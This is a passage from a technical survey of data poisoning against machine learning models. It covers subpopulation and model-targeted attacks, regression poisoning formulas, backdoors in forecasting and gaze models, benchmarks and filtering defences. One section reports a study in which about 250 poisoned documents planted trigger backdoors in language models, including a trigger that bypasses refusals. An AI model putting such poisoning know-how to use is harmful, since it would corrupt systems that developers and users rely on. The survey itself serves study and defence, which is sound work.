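Clusters can help a targeted attacker too. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, on 30 CIFAR-10 images at once, with 500 poisons. It changed 7.2% of the predictions when they picked the images at random from one class and 13.4% when the images came from a single cluster of similar images. Both rates are far below the 90% success rate the method had on one image at a time with the same number of poisons.

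### When no learning algorithm can tell which labels are right

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms can't resist a subpopulation attack. The proof makes strong assumptions about the data and the algorithm:

- The data consist of $k$ groups that don't overlap, and the algorithm knows which group each input belongs to.
- There are two possible labels, and the algorithm gives every member of a group the same one.
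- It chooses that label by looking only at the training labels within the group and going with the majority.

The attacker finds the group with the fewest training examples and adds a copy of each with the opposite label. Both labels are now equally common in that group. Nothing in the data shows which half is genuine, so the algorithm has no basis for keeping its original answer. The smallest of $k$ groups can hold at most $n/k$ of the $n$ training examples, so the attack never needs more than $n/k$ poisons and often needs far fewer. With 1,000 examples in five groups, $n/k$ is 200, but if the rarest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisons will almost certainly be enough.

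The assumptions describe nearest-neighbour classifiers reasonably well, and Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work that extends them to mixture models and to linear models with more parameters than examples. For neural networks, the assumptions are a conjecture with some empirical support. The experiments by Jagielski and colleagues suggest that they hold only in part, because no group fell to 0% accuracy even with two poisoned examples per genuine member. A network also learns from examples outside the group, which the theorem assumes does not happen.

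The theorem applies only to defences that work from the training data without human help. A developer with a carefully checked validation set could see that the classifier performed badly on one group, if the set included enough of that group's members.

### Aiming at a whole model

An attacker can choose the entire model they want the victim to end up with, instead of choosing particular inputs. Gradient Canceling, the availability attack by Lu and colleagues, does this for neural networks, but without a guarantee of reaching the chosen model. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives an attack with such a guarantee for convex models, such as linear support vector machines and logistic regression. The loss of a convex model has a single lowest value and no other valleys where training could get stuck.

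The attacker first finds parameters $w_p$ that do what the attacker wants, for instance misclassify everyone in a given group. Then the attacker builds the poison set one example at a time:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poisons so far, giving parameters $w_t$.
2. Find the example, with any input and any label, that $w_t$ fits badly and $w_p$ fits well:

$$(x^{*}, y^{*}) = \arg\max_{x,\,y}\; \Big[\ell\big(f(x; w_t), y\big) - \ell\big(f(x; w_p), y\big)\Big]$$

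3. Add it to the poisons and return to the first step.

Each new poison is chosen where the current model's loss most exceeds the desired model's. Suya and colleagues prove that, with suitable regularisation, the largest difference in loss between the two models shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log T)/T$, where $T$ is the number of poisons. The attacker can stop at any point and doesn't have to decide in advance how many poisons to add.

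They also prove a lower bound on the number of poisons. If there are too few, some other model will fit the combined data better than $w_p$, and training will settle on that one. Leaving out the regularisation terms, and writing $L_D(w)$ for the total loss of $w$ on the clean data, the number of poisons must satisfy

$$|P| \;\geq\; \frac{L_D(w_p) - L_D(w)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(f(x;w),y) - \ell(f(x;w_p),y)\big]}$$

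for every rival model $w$ that fits the clean data better than $w_p$ does. The numerator measures how much worse the attacker's model fits the clean data than the rival, and the denominator is the most that any single poison can do to make up the difference.

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on three clusters of low-income people in the Adult data. The clean models classified every test member of these clusters correctly, and the attacker wanted them all classified as high-income. Against a support vector machine trained on 15,682 examples, the attack used 1,866 to 2,163 poisons and left at most 0.5% of each cluster correctly classified. With the same number of poisons, an earlier model-targeted method left 6.9% to 20.3% correctly classified. The calculated lower bounds on the number of poisons were 1,667 to 1,863, so no attack could have produced essentially the same models with many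 fewer.

The bound applies to one particular model. Another model that misclassifies the same group might take fewer poisons to reach, and Suya and colleagues didn't search for the one that takes the fewest. The attacker in these experiments knows all the training data and may add any input with any label. Even so, the attack on the support vector machine used about 12 to 14 poisons for every 100 clean examples, whereas poisoning 0.5% of the images was enough for the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10.

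The numerator of the bound suggests why some groups are easier to attack than others. If a model can misclassify a group and still fit everything else well, it loses little on the clean data, and few poisons are enough. This would be true of a small group that lies apart from the rest. But if the group sits in the middle of the data, a linear boundary that misclassifies it will also misclassify many other examples. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that groups near the decision boundary may also be easier to attack because the model is less confident about them.

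*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested whether groups differed in vulnerability only because random label flipping is a weak attack. It attacked many groups in the Adult data with stronger methods that choose both the inputs and the labels, and found that vulnerability still varied widely. A developer therefore can't infer from one group's resistance that the others are safe.

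### A fixed number of poisons or a fixed share

Researchers usually state the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. If a backdoor needs a fixed share, larger training sets make it harder to plant, since an outsider has to supply more material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on large language models, which learn to predict the next word fragment, or token, in a text. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its main experiments don't involve classifiers, but they vary the amount of clean data over a wide range, so they address the question directly.

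Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on about 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

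Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

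The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

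In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, not on how much clean text came between them. Poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same training batch, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

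The result also held for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with openly available parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate for a given number of poisons. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

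The formula from Wang and colleagues offers one possible explanation. If an input occurs only with the trigger, the ideal classifier gives the attacker's answer whatever share of the data is poisoned, because no clean example contradicts the poisoned ones. Adding clean data doesn't change that unless the data contain the trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed then depends on how many the model needs to learn the association, and Souly and colleagues point to evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples. In the fine-tuning experiment, most of the added clean data were harmless instructions, which didn't directly show the model how to treat a harmful request with a trigger.

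By the same reasoning, a fixed number of poisons would not be enough for a subpopulation attack as the training set grows. The poisons have to outweigh the effect of genuine examples from the same group, and the number of those examples doubles if the training set doubles with the same mix of people. Jagielski and colleagues therefore set the number of poisons in proportion to the size of the group. The same reasoning would apply to a backdoor whose trigger sometimes appears in clean data.

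Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or changing language, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. More complex behaviour might need more poisoned samples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 further steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples. An attacker may therefore need more poisoned samples to make a backdoor last until the model is in use than to plant it.

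## Steering the output of a regressor

A classifier's answer either changes or it doesn't, but a regressor's answer can move by any amount, so the attacker has to decide how big a change is worth having. Someone might want a valuation model to price one house 10% too high. Someone else might want their predicted risk to fall below the level at which an insurer refuses cover. If the original prediction was already close to that level, a tiny shift is enough, and if it was far away, even a large shift may achieve nothing. The targeted objective keeps its earlier form, usually with squared error as the loss:

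$$\min_{P}\; \big(f(x_t;\, w^{*}(P)) - y_p\big)^2$$

Here $y_p$ is the number the attacker wants the model to give. The attacker may instead care only about the direction of the error. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error-generic attacks, in which the attacker accepts any error, from error-specific attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular kind of error, such as an overestimate.

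### Identical poisons at the target

For ordinary least squares, the simplest regression method, one can work out exactly what a targeted attack does. The model is $f(x; w) = x^{\top}w$, where one entry of $x$ is always 1 so that the model has a constant term. Let the matrix $X$ hold the $n$ clean training inputs, one per row, and let $y$ hold their responses, the numbers the model learns to predict. Writing $A = X^{\top}X$, the parameters $\hat{w}$ that minimise the squared error satisfy

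$$A\hat{w} = X^{\top}y$$

and the clean model's prediction for the target is $\hat{y}_t = x_t^{\top}\hat{w}$. The attacker now adds $m$ identical poisons, each with the target's features $x_t$ and the response $r$. The new parameters $w'$ satisfy

$$(A + m\,x_t x_t^{\top})\,w' = X^{\top}y + m\,r\,x_t$$

The old parameters satisfy the same equation with $\hat{y}_t$ in place of $r$, because poisons that agree with the model don't move it. Subtracting one from the other, and writing $g = r - \hat{y}_t$ for the gap between the poisons' response and the original prediction, gives

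$$(A + m\,x_t x_t^{\top})(w' - \hat{w}) = m\,g\,x_t$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_t^{\top}A^{-1}$ leaves an equation in two quantities, the shift in the target's prediction, $s = x_t^{\top}(w' - \hat{w})$, and the target's leverage, $h = x_t^{\top}A^{-1}x_t$:

$$s + mh\,s = mh\,g \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad s = \frac{mh}{1+mh}\,g$$

Leverage measures how strongly a point's own response pulls its prediction. A single poison moves the prediction by $h/(1+h)$ of the gap, and more poisons move it further, but it never reaches $r$. The attacker therefore has to give the poisons a response beyond the value they want. Solving for $m$ gives the number of poisons needed:

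$$m \;\geq\; \frac{s}{h\,(g-s)}$$

Suppose responses more than 100 away from the original prediction would look implausible, and the attacker wants a shift of 10. At $h = 0.02$ the formula gives 5.6, so the attacker needs six poisons. At $h = 0.001$ it gives 111.1, so the attacker needs 112. Without the cap, one poison would be enough in either case, with a gap of 510 at $h = 0.02$ and 10,010 at $h = 0.001$. A developer who rejects responses outside a sensible range therefore forces the attacker to use many more poisons.

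Leverage rises with the target's distance from the centre of the training inputs, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction. Isolated targets are therefore the easiest to attack, because few clean examples constrain their predictions. With 1,000 clean examples, the lowest possible leverage is 0.001, and only an input at the exact centre has it. Leverage also depends on the model, because the average over the training examples is the number of parameters divided by $n$. With 1,000 examples, a leverage of 0.02 is four times the average in a model with five parameters, but only average in a model with 20. A typical loan applicant can therefore be as easy to target in a model with many parameters as an unusual applicant is in a model with few.

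Leverage also falls as the training set grows. Doubling the data with the same mix of inputs halves $h$ and doubles the number of poisons needed, so the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, as in a subpopulation attack. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, follows the same formula with a smaller $h$, so the attacker needs more poisons for the same gap.

### The effect on other predictions

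The poisons change the parameters that every prediction depends on. From the equations above, the prediction for any other input $x$ moves by

$$\frac{x^{\top}A^{-1}x_t}{h}\; s$$

Predictions for inputs that resemble the target shift in the same direction as the target's prediction, and those for inputs far enough on the other side of the centre shift the opposite way. Over the clean training inputs, the root-mean-square shift, a kind of average that ignores sign, is $|s|/\sqrt{nh}$. With 1,000 clean examples and $h = 0.02$, six poisons shift the target's prediction by 10.7 and the other predictions by about 2.4 on this measure. For a target at the centre, where $h = 0.001$, 112 poisons raise every prediction by the same 10.1. That attack is hardly targeted, and a routine accuracy check might well reveal it. Attacking an isolated target therefore takes fewer poisons and is easier to hide.

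A poison placed beyond the target in the same direction has more leverage than one at the target and can move the target's prediction more, if the developer accepts such extreme inputs.

### Experiments that raise the overall error

There is little published evidence on targeted poisoning of regressors, because the main experiments measure damage to predictions in general. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) conducted the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, which covered only availability attacks. They noted that the same method would give a targeted attack if the attacker computed the loss only on chosen inputs, but left that to future work.

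The strongest attack by Jagielski and colleagues starts from copies of training examples, with each response moved to the opposite end of the permitted range. It then searches step by step for more damaging poisons, much as Biggio and colleagues did against support vector machines. Earlier attacks on classifiers kept each poison's label fixed during this search. Because a regression response is a number, the attacker can adjust it along with the features, which gave the best results on most of the data sets and models. Jagielski and colleagues used 1,400 records from each of three data sets, on drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with poisons making up as much as 20% of the training data. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose by a factor of 155.7.

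The drug was warfarin, a blood thinner that causes bleeding if the dose is too high and fails to prevent clots if it is too low. The model predicted a patient's weekly dose from genetic and other information. At a poisoning rate of 20%, with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets some weights to zero, the predicted dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, at least 139% for half and at least 359% for a tenth. The paper's text calls these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles. At a rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. The attacker did not choose which patients' predictions would be wrong or what doses the model would predict for them.

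Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, showed that a much smaller share of poisoned data also does harm. They attacked warfarin models with 2% poisons, chosen because each of the data's 59 contributors had supplied 1.7% on average. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and has only a smaller data set of the same kind. The attack, called Flip, picks the examples whose responses lie closest to one end of the permitted range and moves those responses to the other end. Across seven types of model, the median average error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by a median of 21%. Huber regression, which limits the influence of examples with large errors, was almost unaffected. On 26 data sets, 4% poisons roughly doubled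 the mean squared error of most models.

Müller and colleagues also tried a simpler attack from the 2018 paper, which places poisons at the extremes of the feature space. It works on linear models, but with 10% poisons it raised a neural network's mean squared error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Few genuine examples lie at those extremes, so a flexible model can fit the poisons there and the clean data elsewhere. That flexibility should help a targeted attacker, who wants the model to fit poisons around one isolated input without changing its other predictions, but neither paper tested this.

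### Removing the poisons

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which fits the model to the examples that agree with it best:

1. Fit a model to a random subset of the data, as large as the number of clean examples.
2. Compute every example's error under that model and keep the same number of examples, this time those with the smallest errors.
3. Refit the model to these, and repeat until the loss stops changing.

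Against the paper's own attacks on ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM's mean squared error was no more than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data. The paper also proves a bound for training sets with $n$ clean examples and $\alpha n$ poisons. If TRIM finds the best possible subset, its mean squared error on some set of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean examples is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the clean model's training loss. For $\alpha = 0.2$ the factor is 1.25. The bound limits average error, so it gives no guarantee for a single chosen input. TRIM may also settle on a subset that isn't the best one, in which case the bound doesn't apply.

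The defender has to tell TRIM how many poisons there are. Müller and colleagues found that guessing too low leaves poisons in the data, guessing too high removes genuine examples, and both raise the error. Their version, iTrim, tries a series of guesses and stops when removing more examples no longer lowers the training loss much. On the warfarin data with 2% poisons, iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51.

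A targeted attacker could try to get past this kind of filter by using more poisons with less extreme responses. In the example with $h = 0.02$, the six poisons lie about 89 from the fitted model's prediction, so TRIM would probably remove them unless the clean data contain many errors that large. If the attacker reduces the gap from 100 to 20, the poisons lie only 10 from the prediction, but the attacker needs 50 of them to produce the same shift.

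Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that many attackers would accept this trade, because someone who has found a flaw in one sensor can often compromise many identical ones with little extra effort. Their attack balances damage against the risk of detection. It got past the existing defences they tested, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Their formulation allows for targeted attacks, but the attacks they test are again indiscriminate and error-generic.

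*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) offers a theory of what it calls targeted poisoning in linear regression. But it analyses the same signal added to many training examples, which is closer to a backdoor than to an attack that changes the prediction for one unaltered input.

### Backdoors that set a number

Researchers have experimented more with backdoors in regressors. The attacker plants them much as in a classifier, but gives the triggered training examples a chosen number instead of a wrong label. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures the result by attack error, the average distance between the model's output on triggered inputs and the attacker's chosen value. This measure replaces the attack success rate, and a lower value is better for the attacker.

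*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacked models that forecast several related series at once, such as traffic flow at many points on a road network. The attacker wants the forecast to follow a chosen shape whenever the recent data contain a trigger. To plant this backdoor, they insert a trigger four time steps long into the training series, followed by seven steps of the desired shape. The model learns to predict each stretch of data from the one before it, so the shape serves as the label. Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series. They chose moments that a clean model had forecast badly, since these proved easier to attack.

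The attacker must prepare the trigger before the moment it is meant to affect, so they can compute it only from past data. A small network generates the trigger and keeps it within a set size.

The table gives mean absolute errors for 12-step forecasts, averaged over three forecasting models. "Distance" is the error between the forecast and the attacker's target shape. For the clean models, Lin and colleagues measured this distance on inputs without triggers.

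| Data | Clean model, normal error | Clean model, distance | Random triggers, distance | BackTime, normal error | BackTime, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 18.23 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 22.60 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 19.67 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 8.43 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (electricity transformers) | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.14 | 1.41 |

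On every data set except Weather, the poisoned models followed the attacker's shape about as closely as they forecast genuine data, with errors that differed by less than a quarter. Much of this effect did not require carefully designed triggers. On four of the five data sets, random triggers reduced the distance between the forecast and the attacker's shape by at least three quarters as much as BackTime did. *BadTime* (2025) extends such attacks to forecasts of up to 720 steps, compared with 12 for earlier attacks.

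Backdoors can also control the output of models that estimate where a person is looking, which some cars use to check that the driver is paying attention. In *SecureGaze*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) used five methods to plant backdoors in models trained on two sets of face photographs. On triggered images, the average difference between the estimated direction and the one the attacker chose ranged from 0.72 to 3.25 degrees. One method was a clean-label backdoor, which had to be adapted because a regressor has no classes. In the adapted version, the attacker put the trigger only on photographs of people who were already looking in nearly the desired direction.

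Another test used a physical trigger, a piece of white tape on the face. The model had been trained on photographs with a white square added digitally. Four volunteers followed a marker around the corners of a computer screen. With the tape on, the average estimate for each person was between 0.98 and 1.71 degrees from the attacker's direction. Without it, the distance was between 9.77 and 18.9 degrees, because the model was following the volunteers' real gaze.

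A numerical output makes such backdoors harder to find. Many defences for classifiers check each class in turn for a small change that would push every input into that class, but a regressor has infinitely many possible outputs to check. Du and colleagues instead look for a small change that makes the outputs for different inputs nearly the same value, whatever that value is. They also found that the backdoor involves all the values fed into the last layer, whereas in a classifier a few can be enough to make the attacker's class score highest. Methods that remove a few suspicious neurons therefore work poorly on regressors.

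*SecureGaze* builds on the same idea. It distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 92.5% accuracy on one data set and 94.5% on the other, though on the first it wrongly flagged three of the 20 clean models. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger and correct labels raised the attack error to between 9.57 and 19.2 degrees. When Du and colleagues altered one of the attacks to evade detection, the detector's accuracy fell to 67.5%, but the attack error rose from 1.5 to 10.8 degrees, so the attacker lost most of the control the backdoor had given.

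## Re-tests of the attacks and tests of defences

Most of the success rates given so far come from the papers that proposed the attacks, and each paper chose its own network, training method, pixel limit and targets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran four attacks on image classifiers through the same tests. Feature collision and Convex Polytope are targeted attacks, while the attack by Turner and colleagues and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack are clean-label backdoors.

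### Changing the original settings one at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first rebuilt one of the original experiments for each attack, changing only how they chose the targets. The original papers had used few trials and often a single pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per attack, each with a randomly chosen target, wrong class, set of base images and one of ten separately trained copies of the network. Then they changed one part of the set-up at a time.

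| Setting | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Turner and colleagues' backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training, with random crops and mirroring | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the network | 4% | 88% (unchanged) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel limit of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pre-training on a separate data set | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
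| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (unchanged) | 2% |
| Target picture mirrored | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

Two entries are unchanged because the original experiment already had that feature. The paper reports 19% in its main text and 12% in its appendix for Convex Polytope under standard training.

The success of feature collision depended on almost every test condition. Its original test used a variant of AlexNet and put no fixed limit on pixel changes, and some of the resulting clean-label poisons were unrecognisable as the animal on their label. Convex Polytope was more robust, but it also mostly failed when the attacker didn't know the model's architecture. The researchers couldn't photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again, so they mirrored the target image instead. Mirroring is a milder change than a new angle or different light, but it still more than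 halved Convex Polytope's success.

The choice of classes affected success rates less than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest. They write that the rates change dramatically when the classes are picked at random, but feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair of classes and 92% on random pairs. Convex Polytope's rates were 83% and 88%, a difference within the chance error of 100 trials.

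They also kept the poisoned share at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while that of Turner and colleagues' backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. Results for two attacks that each poisoned 1% of the data therefore can't be compared if the data sets differed in size, because the size may affect which attack looks stronger.

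### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then fixed a set of tasks for comparing attacks. Each task has a pixel limit of 8 and uses the same randomly drawn targets for every attack. In the fine-tuning task on CIFAR-10, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 different classes, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch task, the attacker may alter 500 of 50,000 images. The tasks on TinyImageNet allow 250 poisons. The table gives the results for the targeted attacks.

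| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned, known network | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned, known network | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
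| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

The two backdoors never succeeded more than 10% of the time. No attack in the table did much better than that against an unknown network. The 26% figure for gradient matching is an average over three architectures, only one of which the attacker knew.

The from-scratch results on TinyImageNet come from only 25 trials. Bullseye Polytope had just three more successes than gradient matching, so the results don't establish that either attack is stronger.

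Results against unknown networks change when the attacker can poison more images. When the attacker could poison 250 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images and crafted the poisons on several architectures at once, feature collision succeeded in 69% of the black-box tests and Convex Polytope in 37%. Feature collision is the older attack, and its better result was unexpected given Zhu and colleagues' experiments with five poisons. Few attackers could supply a tenth of the data, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the most frequent website supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 pictures.

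### Easy and hard targets

Every figure in the benchmark is an average over random targets. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked why some test images are easier to poison than others. The later version, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argues that such averages are misleading.

Across the 900 aeroplane and wrong-class pairings described earlier, gradient matching succeeded 78.94% of the time, but few pairings were near that average. The attack worked in all eight runs for 528 pairings and in fewer than 40% of runs for 157.

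Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which targets are hard without attacking them. Their first measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The developer trains $M$ clean models from different random parameters, checks each one's answer for the target after each of $N$ passes through the data, and counts how often it is right:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (m, n) \text{ for which } f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t}{M \times N}$$

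Here $f_{m,n}$ is model $m$ after pass $n$, and $y_t$ is the target's true label. With $M = 100$ and $N = 40$, each CIFAR-10 image gets 4,000 checks. An image that the models classify correctly from early in training onwards should be hard to poison. If their predictions keep changing, the image probably lies near a decision boundary. When the true label isn't available, the developer can use the dominant prediction score, which is the share of checks that gave the most common prediction.

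Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 attacks on the 50 highest-EPA and 50 lowest-EPA images from each class. For aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones.

Some of that gap arises without any poisoning, because the clean models already misclassify many low-EPA images, sometimes as the class the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of the 9,000 pairings from a later analysis for this reason. Their fine-tuning experiment is a fairer test because it used only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. In that experiment, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA targets and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

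A larger budget helps little when the target is hard. On the ten images with the highest EPA, raising the budget from 1% to 5% of the training data increased gradient matching's success rate only from 64% to 72.5%. On the ten with the lowest EPA, a budget of 0.1% was enough for 70% success.

### How well the measures predict success

The comparisons above are between extreme cases. Across 200 aeroplane images picked at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for about 26%. The dominant prediction score was a somewhat weaker predictor of success for both attacks. Xu and colleagues take the consistent negative sign as confirmation, but a developer who used EPA to rank ordinary images would learn very little about how vulnerable most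 of them are to gradient matching.

EPA failed to predict attack success on TinyImageNet. With one choice of wrong class, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of high-EPA targets and 25% of low-EPA ones, although the low-EPA targets were predicted to be easier to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and the models' predictions are erratic during training. EPA worked well on CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG-13. With "bird" as the wrong class, the attack's success rate was 21.9% on high-EPA targets, 78.1% on medium-EPA targets and 100% on low-EPA targets.

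A simpler measure, the finished model's confidence in the right answer, didn't predict which images were easier to attack. In one test the model was 99.85% confident on one group of aeroplanes and 99.99% on another, but gradient matching succeeded on 46.8% of the first group and 90.5% of the second.

EPA is also the same for every wrong class, although an aeroplane may be easy to pass off as a bird and hard to pass off as a frog. Two further measures take the class into account. The poisoning distance $\delta$ is the smallest single step that changes the answer when the clean parameters $w_c$ move against the gradient $g$ of the loss for $y_p$ on the target:

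$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}$$

The other measure, $\tau$, is Lu and colleagues' threshold calculated for the parameters reached by that step. It is how many poisons it would take to make training settle at those parameters, and isn't a minimum for the attack as a whole.

For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong class to induce with the hardest. Both $\delta$ and $\tau$ were lower for the easiest class in eight of ten cases, though the difference between the averages was small compared with the spread between images. Computing $\delta$ requires only a trained model and takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong classes, whereas EPA requires 100 training runs.

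So an average success rate over random targets overstates the danger to a prediction that models learn early and reliably, and understates the danger from an attacker who can choose among many targets or whose only target happens to be an unusual image. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, which is a good way to measure an attack's strength. But a developer's worst case is the easiest target, for which the published averages understate the risk.

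### Defences built into training

The easiest defence to adopt is randomly cropping and mirroring the training images, which most developers already do. Schwarzschild and colleagues weakened all four attacks by switching to standard training, which includes these alterations. The alterations also raised a clean ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 95.0%. But when Geiping and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who knew of it, gradient matching recovered almost all its success once the attacker applied the same alterations while crafting the poisons.

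Stronger versions of the idea add random noise to the training images or blend pairs of images and their labels. A poison works through small, precisely chosen pixel changes. Noise of a similar size can mask those changes, but it may also hide detail that the model needs.

In adversarial training on poisons, the developer crafts new poisons against some of the model's own examples during training and trains the model to keep the right answers anyway. Crafting these poisons adds work to every stage of training, and the protection may not carry over to attacks that work differently from the one the developer imitated.

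### Filtering by neighbours and by gradients

Other defences try to find the poisons and delete them. Deep k-NN, from 2020, removes a training image if its label differs from the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space. This suits feature collision, where a poison labelled "frog" sits among aeroplanes. EPIC, from 2022, groups examples with similar gradients during training and drops those left isolated, on the theory that effective poisons pull the parameters in directions that few other examples share.

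*SAGE* compares both with its own method, also called SAGE, on the three standard targeted attacks. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16. The victim fine-tunes an existing network in the first two attacks and trains from scratch in the third.

| Attack (success and accuracy without defence) | Defence | Success after | Poisons removed | All images removed | Accuracy after |
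|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (25%, 94.6%) | Deep k-NN | 10% | 85 | 273 | 94.3% |
| | EPIC | 0% | 454 | 9,190 | 94.7% |
| | SAGE | 0% | 497 | 769 | 93.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope (100%, 94.6%) | Deep k-NN | 0% | 176 | 363 | 93.9% |
| | EPIC | 15% | 481 | 9,237 | 94.6% |
| | SAGE | 0% | 496 | 832 | 93.8% |
| Gradient matching (95%, 94.9%) | Deep k-NN | 10% | 39 | 225 | 90.1% |
| | EPIC | 5% | 60 | 20,174 | 87.9% |
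| | SAGE | 5% | 480 | 897 | 89.9% |

Each success rate in the table comes from 20 trials, so 5% is a single success, and a difference of one or two successes is too small to rank one defence above another.

Deep k-NN stopped Bullseye Polytope in this test, although it left about two thirds of the poisons in place. Presumably it removed the ones nearest the target, which have the most neighbours from the target's class and contribute most to the attack. EPIC found nearly all the poisons in the fine-tuning tests but deleted almost a fifth of the data. Against gradient matching, it found fewer poisons than random deletion would have. It deleted 40% of the training set but only 60 of the 500 poisons, while deleting a random 40% would have removed about 200.

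In the gradient matching results, accuracy fell by almost five points after deep k-NN removed 225 of 50,000 images, which is too few to plausibly explain the drop. Accuracy fell by a similar amount or more after every other defence. Meta-Sift, another filter in the comparison, found only 24 of the 500 poisons when the pixel limit was 8, yet the attack's success fell from 75% to 20%. The defended and undefended networks probably differed in some other part of their training. If so, the filters contributed less to stopping this attack, and to the loss of accuracy, than they appear to in the table.

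In these tests, the attacker didn't know about either filter and didn't try to evade them. Schwarzschild and colleagues had noted in 2020 that few researchers had studied attacks designed to avoid detection.

### Cleaning with a few verified examples

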